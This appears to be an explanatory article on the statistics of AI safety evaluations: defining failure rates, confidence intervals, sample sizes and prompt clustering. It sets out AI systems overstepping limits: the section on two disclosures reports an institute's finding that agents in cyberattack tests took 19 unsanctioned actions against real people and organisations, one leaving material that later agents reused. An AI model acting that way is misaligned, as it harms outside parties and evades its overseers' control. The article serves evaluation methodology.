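# How many trials a safety evaluation needs before its failure rate can be trusted

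## What does a measured failure rate estimate?

In a safety evaluation, researchers give an AI model a set of inputs and count how often the result is unsafe. The inputs may be requests for help with a crime, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, or long tasks in which the model works as an agent, using software tools on its own. Developers publish the resulting percentages when they release a model. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such tests as their main empirical evidence.

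These percentages are estimates, because a language model generates its responses by random sampling. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal in one run and full compliance in another. Each prompt has a distribution of possible responses, and some share of that distribution is unsafe. Researchers cannot observe this share directly, so they draw a few responses, have a grader mark each one as safe or unsafe, and use the unsafe share of the sample as an estimate.

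### Trials, counts and errors

A *trial* is one scored run of the model. In a chatbot test it is usually one response to one prompt, but it can be much longer. For example, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. The natural trial here is a whole session, and the reviewing model is the *grader*. A *failure* is a trial that the grader marks as unsafe under a fixed rule.

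What counts as one trial matters most in red teaming, where people or programs try to make the model misbehave. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because the probes depend on one another. A second trial requires restarting the campaign with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

Each prompt has a *per-prompt failure probability*, the chance that one fresh response to it is a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) defines it for a fixed model, fixed sampling settings and a fixed way of judging. It depends on all three, so a stricter grader raises the probability even if the model stays the same. In the paper's check on 200 responses, the automated grader and a human agreed 80.0% of the time, so "failure" in its results means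 failure according to that grader.

Prompts also come in *families*, groups built from one template, topic or style of attack, whose outcomes tend to be similar. Capability tests have families too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the example of MGSM, a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are translations of only 250.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 independent trials, each with a 1% chance of failing. They should expect ten failures, though seven or thirteen would be unremarkable. The number of failures in independent trials with the same failure probability follows the *binomial distribution*. Its standard deviation, the typical distance of the count from its expected value, is here √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 failures. Dividing this by the 1,000 trials gives the *standard error* of the measured rate, about 0.31 percentage points.

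A *confidence interval* is a range, calculated from the evaluation's results, that estimates the true failure rate. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated evaluations, would produce ranges containing the true rate 95% of the time. The 95% describes the method's long-run performance, since any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. The simplest method extends the range about two standard errors to either side of the measured rate, but it works badly when failures are few.

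All of this arithmetic assumes that the responses are independent. That holds for one response to each of a thousand prompts drawn separately at random, but not for a thousand responses to fifty prompts, because responses to the same prompt share that prompt's failure probability. The intraclass correlation measures how strongly responses to the same prompt resemble one another.

### Four quantities with one name

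Even with a flawless grader and unlimited trials, "the failure rate" would be ambiguous. For example, a test might have 1,000 prompts, 50 of which each have a 20% chance of failure on any response, while the other 950 never fail. A report on this test could give at least four different numbers as the failure rate.

| Quantity | How it follows from the per-prompt probabilities | Value in the example |
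|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that fail | Their average over all prompts | 1% |
| Share of prompts that can ever fail | The share of prompts with a probability above zero | 5% |
| Rate within a family | Their average over the prompts of that family | From 0% to 20%, depending on the grouping |
| Rate of the worst prompt | The largest of them | 20% |

The family rate depends on how the fragile prompts are distributed across families. Suppose the 1,000 prompts form 20 families of 50. If all the fragile prompts belong to one family, that family fails on 20% of responses, the other nineteen never fail, and the overall rate is 1%. If the fragile prompts are spread as evenly as possible, each family contains two or three and fails on 0.8% or 1.2% of responses, but the overall rate is still 1%.

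These numbers are useful for different decisions. A company that wants to forecast unsafe replies needs the first. At a 1% failure rate, a million responses would include about 10,000 failures, provided that users' prompts resemble those in the test. An attacker can choose the prompt and try it repeatedly. On a prompt that fails 20% of the time, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one unsafe reply, however low the average failure rate is on the other 950 prompts.

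The measured share of failing responses has the right expected value at any number of trials, and extra trials only reduce the noise around it. The share of prompts *seen* to fail starts too low and rises as each prompt is given more responses. The fragile prompts, 5% of the total, each fail a fifth of the time, so with one response per prompt, 1% of prompts show a failure on average. The expected figure is 3.4% with five responses per prompt and reaches 5.0% at about twenty-five. A report that "5% of prompts failed" is therefore incomplete without the number of responses per prompt.

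Broadwater and Broadwater observed this on real models. They tested two fairly small models on the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised by risk category, first with five responses per prompt and then in a separate run with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554 (27% of the set). For Gemma 3n E4B, the share of unsafe responses was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of prompts with at least one rose from 84 to 290.

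Gemma's result is similar to the running example. Its response rate was below 1%, and all the failures in the deeper run came from about 5% of the prompts. Those 290 prompts failed on roughly 12% of their responses on average. Real prompts do not divide neatly into a fragile group and a perfectly safe one. If most prompts had some tiny chance of failure, the share seen to fail would keep rising as more responses were sampled, and "prompts that can ever fail" would come to include nearly all of them. In practice the phrase needs a cut-off, such as prompts that fail more than once in a thousand responses, or a stated number of attempts.

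By contrast, a small sample tends to overstate the failure rate of the worst prompt. Suppose the evaluators take five responses to each of the 1,000 prompts and report the highest failure share. Each of the 50 fragile prompts has about a 6% chance of failing at least three times out of five, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 95%. The report would then almost always put the worst prompt's failure rate at 60% or more, even though no prompt in the set fails more than 20% of the time. Running the worst-scoring prompt again and using only the fresh responses to estimate its failure rate removes this bias.

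### These prompts, or prompts like them

After settling on one of the four, evaluators must also choose whether the measured rate describes the exact prompts in the test or a larger population of which those prompts are a sample. On the fixed-test reading, the true rate is what they would find if they ran the same prompts forever, while on the population reading they would also have to keep drawing new prompts.

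Miller assumes that a test's questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, so the test score estimates the model's average score across that population. He splits the score on each question into the average the model would get over endless repetition and a random part that differs from one response to the next. Repeating the same questions averages out the random part but doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions were drawn.

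In the running example, suppose 5% of the prompts in the population are fragile, and the evaluators draw 1,000 prompts and take 20 responses to each. If the draw happens to contain exactly 50 fragile prompts, then 1,000 of the 20,000 responses each have a 20% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is 200, with a standard deviation of about 12.6. The measured failure rate therefore estimates the rate on these 1,000 prompts with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points.

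But the draw may not contain exactly 50 fragile prompts. The number varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of about 6.9, so lists with 43 or 57 are common, and their true rates are 0.86% and 1.14%. This variation adds a standard error of 0.14 points. Combined with the error from randomness in the responses, it gives a standard error of about 0.15 points for the population rate (independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares). The same 20,000 responses therefore have two correct standard errors, and the one for the population rate is nearly two and a half times the one for the rate on this particular list.

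If a developer wants to know whether an update made the model worse on a standing list of prompts, the fixed-test reading is enough. A claim about how the model will behave with users requires the population reading, and so also requires an argument that the test resembles a random sample from a relevant population. That argument is often weak, because people usually write or collect test prompts and rarely sample them from a defined population. *Claude 2*, Anthropic's 2023 model announcement, described the company's internal red-team test as using "a large representative set of harmful prompts", which suggests the population reading but leaves unclear what the set represents.

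### Two disclosures and their units

The safety results for Claude 2 are old, but they are still a useful example because the published count is exact. Kaur reports from the model card (the technical document accompanying the release) that Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and that four responses, or 1.2%, were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as an independent trial, Kaur computes a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

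The card also states that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses in all. The four failures are a count of prompts. The card doesn't disclose how many responses failed, so we can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience. If one bad response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses failed, for a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card adds only that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, so that failure happened more than once.

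Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that Anthropic had given the model 328 harmful prompts and that four of them drew a harmful response, but it did not mention the five attempts. A reader would naturally take the result as four bad responses out of 328, a figure that the card does not support.

In the summer of 2026, a more serious disclosure raised the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had been running agents on simulated computer networks to measure their skill at cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. On his blog, Willison (2026) quoted a sentence from the accompanying technical report that gives the 19 actions and the 122 runs but omits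 the number of runs in which the actions occurred.

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives the average number of actions per run, 15.6%. This is not a failure rate, because a few runs with many actions could push it above 100%. AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one agent's sustained line of activity. If each run counts as one trial, the failure rate is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%. That rate is an average over seven models with very different records. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which therefore accounts for the other nine runs.

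| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The rate of 9 in 43, or 21%, describes these runs under these conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In a number of runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left public messages and reusable material for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had, so an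 interval that treats all 122 as independent trials would probably be too narrow.

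## How many independent trials does a stated precision need?

The usual sample-size formulas assume that trials are independent and that each has the same chance p of failing. A test meets both conditions when researchers draw a new prompt at random for each trial and take one response to it, even if some prompts fail much more often than others. In the running example, 5% of prompts fail on 20% of their responses, so a trial on a freshly drawn prompt always has a 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% chance of failing. A test that takes several responses to the same prompt needs more trials than the numbers below.

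### From a margin of error to a number of trials

Score each failure as 1 and each safe response as 0. A single trial then has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of failures in n trials has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n turns it into a rate and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

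When failures are plentiful, the measured rate roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Evaluators who want to be within a margin e of the true rate, at 95% confidence, can therefore set 1.96 standard errors equal to e and solve for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Charts of benchmark results often have error bars that extend only one standard error on each side. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, although readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Doubling the bar's length gives an approximate 95% interval.

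The margin e is absolute, measured in percentage points. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) reports a study that used 384 different attacks, the number this formula gives for a margin of five points and p = 0.5. That value of p is the standard cautious choice because p(1 − p) is largest there, but it is cautious only for an absolute margin. If 1% of attacks succeeded, 384 independent trials would produce about four successes, and the 95% margin would be about one percentage point, as large as the rate.

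For rare failures it makes more sense to state the margin as a fraction r of the true rate. Substituting e = rp gives:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r²p)

To measure a 1% rate to within a fifth of its value (between 0.8% and 1.2%), evaluators need 3.8416 × 0.99 / (0.04 × 0.01), or about 9,500 trials.

| True rate | Within 1 percentage point | Within half the rate | Within a fifth | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
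| 10% | 3,458 | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 381 | 1,522 | 9,508 | 38,032 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 15,352 | 95,944 | 383,776 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 153,649 | 960,304 | 3,841,216 |

As the failure rate falls, the number of trials needed decreases in the absolute column and increases in the relative column. At a rate of 0.01%, four trials are enough for a margin of one percentage point, because all four will almost certainly be safe and an estimate of 0% is within that margin. But the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.5%.

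### Precision depends on the number of failures

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, and the standard error divided by the rate is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 failures, whether they occur in 9,600 trials or 960,000. Estimating it to within a tenth takes four times as many failures.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one attacking model succeeded in 1.67% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.13% to 2.45%, and another in 13.00%, with an interval of 11.39% to 14.80%. Both intervals match what 1,500 attempts per model would give, which means about 25 successes for the weaker attacker and 195 for the stronger one. With the same number of trials, the upper limit is 47% above the estimate for the weaker attacker but only 14% above it for the stronger one.

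The formula also requires a value for p, the failure rate the evaluation is meant to measure. Planners have to guess it from a pilot run or an earlier model, and if they guess too high, the estimate will be less precise than planned. If they plan 9,508 trials for a 1% rate and the true rate is 0.5%, they will see about 48 failures and get a margin of 28% of the rate instead of the planned 20%.

### Intervals when failures are few

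After the run, evaluators know the measured rate but not p. The simple interval, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate and uses that rate in place of p to calculate the standard error. If there were no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. With one, two or three failures in a test of any reasonable size, the lower limit is negative.

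A sample that happens to contain too few failures also gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the lowest estimates have the shortest intervals. At a true rate of 1%, for example, 37% of evaluations with 100 trials find no failures, and their intervals all miss the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 63% of the time. With 1,000 trials it does so about 93% of the time, but nearly all the misses are too low. The upper limit is below the true rate in 6.6% of evaluations, compared with the 2.5% that a 95% interval should allow.

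Three other intervals avoid these problems.

The *Wilson interval* uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. It keeps every rate p for which the measured rate m lies within 1.96 of p's own standard errors, that is, for which |m − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the limits. With z = 1.96, they are:

[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

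The term z²/2n moves the centre of the interval away from zero, and the term z²/4n² keeps its width positive when m is zero.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities directly. If k trials failed, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. With no failures, the lower limit is zero. Statisticians call this interval exact because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate and the number of trials, but it is usually wider than necessary.

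The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution describing the evaluators' beliefs about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution after k failures in n trials is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The middle 95% of this distribution is a *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the rate if the prior is accepted.

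In *PresenceBench* (2026), for example, human raters judged 90 responses from Claude and found that three (3.33%) fell below a minimum safety standard.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 failures in 90 trials |
|---|---|
| Normal | −0.38% to 7.04% |
| Wilson | 1.14% to 9.35% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.69% to 9.43% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 1.21% to 9.33% |

The last three methods give nearly the same upper limit, which is usually the number that matters most in a safety decision. The normal interval's upper limit is about a quarter lower. The benchmark's report gives the Clopper-Pearson interval.

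Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95% at every size, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take only a few lines of code.

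Bowyer and colleagues' simulations understate the problem for safety tests, because rates drawn uniformly are rarely close to zero. They also ran simulations with success rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, so the lowest fixed failure rate they examined was 5%. The paper's full title warns against using the normal method with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", although they deliberately avoid naming an exact cut-off. A few hundred trials would be too few for rare failures. At a 1% failure rate, the normal interval does about as well with 1,000 trials as it did on average in their simulations with 100.

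### Bounding one model's rate after a clean result

A *clean result* is an evaluation with no observed failures. If the true rate is p, each trial is safe with probability 1 − p, and all n are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean result less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

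upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever the medical literature reports a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples of more than 30 patients.

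For 520 trials with no failures, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 responses. This one-sided limit places the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval places only 2.5% there, which raises the upper limit to 0.71%, so a report should state which of the two it uses. With one failure in the 520 trials, the one-sided limit would have been about 0.9%.

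*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) follows this practice in testing an automated evaluation procedure, which wrongly admitted none of 20 components in a control condition. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-admission rate and compares it with a 20% tolerance fixed in advance. It explicitly does not conclude that the procedure has no false positives.

When no trial fails, the Bayesian method gives a less settled answer because the result depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, 520 trials without a failure put the rate below 0.57% with 95% probability. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance, gives more weight to rates near zero and lowers that limit to 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and argues for a prior that includes everything already known about the risk. This advice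 is hard to apply in a safety evaluation, since a developer's prior confidence in its own model is part of what outsiders want to check. The one-sided limit needs no prior, so it is the better figure to publish, even if a decision-maker later combines it with other evidence.

The expression (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the chance of false reassurance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of showing no failures in 520 trials. The chance is 95% at a rate of 0.01% and 0.5% at a rate of 1%, so a result with no failures would be surprising at 1% but not at 0.1%. These are the chances of seeing no failures *given* each rate. Calculating the probability that a model with no observed failures has a particular rate would again require a prior.

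To keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, evaluators need 299 trials if the true failure rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. If none of those trials fails, the upper confidence limit is just below the same rate. However, a model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and even one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once. A 299-trial evaluation that allows no failures is therefore quite likely to reject models that meet a 1% limit. A larger evaluation that tolerates a few failures would better separate them from models that don't.

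### Shifting belief by a stated factor

A clean result can also change the odds between two specific hypotheses about a model. Kaur compares a worrying failure rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

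Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely before testing. The probability of seeing no failures in 520 trials is 0.54% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one. That result therefore shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 13.7, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 6.8%. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, the probabilities of seeing no failures are 59% and 77%. The same result then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 44%.

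For a shift by a factor F, the required number of clean trials is:

n = ln F / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)] ≈ 2 ln F / p

Shifting the odds tenfold in favor of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate takes 458 failure-free trials, and doing the same for 0.05% over 0.1% takes 4,602. This standard is stricter than a 95% upper limit. The 299 failure-free trials that set an upper limit of 1% shift the odds between 1% and 0.5% by a factor of only about 4.5, because a model with the lower rate would usually have failed at least once in 299 trials too.

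In Kaur's decision rule, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor equal to the prior odds that the model is unsafe, multiplied by how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse and the prior odds are even, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials for the 1% rate and 9,204 for the 0.1% rate. Very rare failures require an impractical number of trials. Kaur calculates that 100,000 clean trials can shift the odds by even a factor of two only if the higher rate is above about 0.0014%.

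Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, which is true but easy to misread. If the two possible failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54 and is stronger evidence than a clean result. If they are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is stronger, but both results favour the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 trials, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure favours the lower rate by a factor of about 6.8. The comparison gives no reason to disregard a failure, especially one that matters in itself because it shows that the model can do something dangerous.

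### Detecting that one model fails half as often as another

Comparing two models takes far more trials, because both measured rates are uncertain. Suppose evaluators run n independent trials on each model, and the true rates are p₁ and p₂. The variance of the difference between the measured rates is the sum of their separate variances:

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

A one-sided test at the 5% level declares an improvement when the measured difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. The *power* of the test is the chance that it will do so when the improvement is real. For 80% power, the true difference must be a further 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.486 in total. Solving for n gives:

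n = 2.486² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 1% and 0.5%, this comes to 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 3,700 trials per model. The evaluators should expect about 37 failures from the first model and 18 from the second. A two-sided test, which would also detect a deterioration, needs about 4,670 trials per model.

The following table compares the three claims. The last column assumes 80% power and a one-sided test.

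| Higher or bounded rate | Clean trials to bound the rate at 95% | Clean trials for a tenfold shift towards half the rate | Trials per model to detect half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 43 | 341 |
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 37,065 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 370,923 |

For small rates, the three columns are close to 3/p, 4.6/p and 37/p. A test can therefore be large enough to bound one model's failure rate but less than a tenth of the size needed to show that a new version halved that rate.

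With few failures, even a large apparent difference can be inconclusive. In *PresenceBench*, 6 of 72 responses fell below the safety standard when the model worked under an added orchestration policy, compared with 1 of 72 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so the paper treats the result as a hypothesis to test. If the true rates equaled the observed rates, a two-sided test with 80% power would need about 147 responses in each condition, roughly twice the 72 tested, and it would need more if the true difference were smaller.

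Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of trials needed. Miller shows that analysing the difference on each prompt reduces the variance when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. The saving is modest for rare failures. In the running example, suppose a new version is fragile on the same 5% of prompts but fails on 10% of responses to them, down from 20%. With one response per prompt from each version, pairing cuts the required number of prompts by about 13%, from 3,700 to 3,200. Pairing would not reduce the number if the two versions were fragile on unrelated prompts.

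### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. In the main scenario, one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. For each suite size, Kaur simulated the comparison 8,000 times and counted how often a one-sided test detected the difference. None of the eight suites reached 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely cited collections of adversarial prompts, reached 22.6% and 18.7%.

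The table recomputes the main figures for five of the suites from the formulas above.

| Suite | Prompts | Power, 1% against 0.5% | Upper limit after a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 16% | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 18% | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 20% | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 24% | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench subset | 2,100 | 59% | 0.14% | 12% |

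The power figures agree with Kaur's simulations to within two percentage points. They are slightly too high for the smaller suites, where the normal approximation is based on only a few failures. The other two columns match Kaur's reported values.

The suites do better on claims about a single model. At a 1% failure rate, AdvBench is large enough for a clean result to bound the rate and to shift the odds tenfold from 1% towards 0.5%. At 0.1%, even a twofold shift towards half the rate takes 1,386 clean trials. Of the five suites in the table, only the SafetyBench subset has that many questions, but it is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, which makes it a poor fit. XSTest is also a poor fit, because the 250 prompts that Kaur counts are harmless requests meant to show whether a model refuses too much. Kaur acknowledges both mismatches but defends using one scale for all eight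 suites because developers cite them all in support of similar claims about deployment.

The audit has a single author, and its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand. Its weak point is the assumed failure rates. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and applied the same rates to all of them: 8% for common harms, 2.5% and 0.3% for rarer ones, and 1% for the main scenario. These rates are anchored to published estimates, which Kaur calls sparse. The calculations also treat all prompts as independent, which overstates a suite's statistical power if many of its prompts are variations on one another.

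Whether a suite is large enough depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. At 8%, four of the eight suites have enough prompts to detect a halving of the rate. The two models that Broadwater and Broadwater tested on AIRBench gave unsafe responses about 7.5% and 0.63% of the time. Detecting a halving would take about 460 independent trials per version for the first model and about 5,900 for the second, so a suite the size of AdvBench would be large enough for the first but less than a tenth of the size needed for the second.

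## Should the budget go to more prompts or to repeated runs?

A published test suite has a fixed number of prompts, so the easiest way to get more trials is to run each prompt several times. But responses to the same prompt are not independent, so they give a less precise estimate of the overall failure rate than the same number of responses to new prompts would. The loss of precision depends on how the model's failures are distributed across prompts.

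### Variance between and within prompts

Suppose evaluators draw N prompts at random from a population and take R responses to each. Prompt i has failure probability pᵢ, and the average of pᵢ over the population is μ, the rate the evaluators want to know. The share of failures they observe on a single prompt differs from μ for two reasons. First, the prompt may be riskier or safer than average. The *between-prompt variance* B measures how much pᵢ varies across prompts. Second, the R responses may include more or fewer failures than expected for that prompt. A single response to prompt i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this variance over the population is the *within-prompt variance* W. Averaging R responses reduces W to W/R.

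These two deviations are uncorrelated, so the failure share of one randomly drawn prompt has variance B + W/R. The overall rate is the average of N such shares:

variance of the rate = (B + W/R) / N

More prompts shrink both terms, while more runs per prompt shrink only W/R. With one response per prompt, B + W equals μ(1 − μ), the variance of a single independent trial. For a given μ, this total is the same however failures are spread across prompts, but the spread determines how much of it repeated runs can remove.

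In the running example, 5% of prompts fail on 20% of responses, so B = 0.05 × 0.2² − 0.01² = 0.0019 and W = 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008. Unlimited repetition would eliminate W's contribution and cut the variance from 0.0099/N to 0.0019/N, a factor of 5.2. If a model instead always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the others, its overall rate is also 1%, but W is zero and B is 0.0099. Repetition then doesn't reduce the variance, because every response to a given prompt has the same result.

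The table gives the standard error of the population rate, in percentage points, for 1,000 prompts. The last column applies to both models and gives the standard error for the same number of responses if each came from a different prompt.

| Responses per prompt | 5% of prompts fail on 20% of responses | 1% of prompts always fail | Same number of responses, all to new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
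| 5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0 |

With one response per prompt, both models would show about ten failures in 1,000 trials, and nothing in the data would distinguish them.

### What a repeated response is worth

The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the between-prompt share of the total variance, B/(B + W). It is 0.19 in the running example and 1 for the model that always fails on the same prompts. When failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance, c, that a prompt that has just failed will fail again on the next response. (The exact value is (c − μ)/(1 − μ).) So ρ depends mainly on how often the fragile prompts fail, and hardly at all on how many there are.

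The *design effect* is the variance of the rate from grouped responses divided by the variance from the same number of independent ones:

design effect = [(B + W/R) / N] / [(B + W) / (NR)] = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who needed it for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. Confidence intervals widen by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. The running example, with 1,000 prompts and 20 responses to each, has a design effect of 4.6, so its 20,000 responses give about as much information as 4,300 independent ones. Evaluators can use the effective sample size in the binomial formulas to get a rough interval, though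 Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic.

Repeated responses to one prompt cannot provide more information than 1/ρ independent responses, no matter how many there are. In the running example, that limit is 5.2. The same limit applies to repeated grading. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten verdicts from one automated grader on the same item provided as much information as between one and two independent verdicts.

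Even a modest correlation between responses to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each prompt has many responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was only 0.171, but the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the paper reports that its intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined whom models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, so its 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Both studies grouped responses from several models under each prompt, so these correlations don't describe repeated runs of a single model.

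### Choosing the number of runs

If every response costs the same and new prompts are free, the budget fixes the total number of responses, n = NR. The variance is then (RB + W)/n, which rises with R whenever prompts differ in failure rate, so running each prompt once gives the most precise estimate. With 5,000 responses in the running example, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points for 5,000 prompts run once, 0.19 for 1,000 prompts run five times and 0.30 for 250 prompts run twenty times.

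New prompts are rarely free, because someone has to write and check them. Suppose a prompt costs c₁ to prepare and each response costs c₂ to generate and grade. A prompt with R runs then costs c₁ + Rc₂, and for a given budget the variance is proportional to:

(B + W/R) × (c₁ + Rc₂)

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on R. The term RBc₂ rises with R and Wc₁/R falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the resulting best number of runs:

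R* = √[(W/B) × (c₁/c₂)]

If preparing a prompt costs as much as 100 responses, the best number of runs per prompt in the running example is about 20, and any number from 10 to 40 gives a standard error within 4% of the minimum. For the model that always fails on the same prompts, the formula gives zero, so evaluators should run each prompt once.

*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested the trade-off on AI agents that answer questions by searching a collection of web pages. It compared two search strategies under three designs, each using about 34 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

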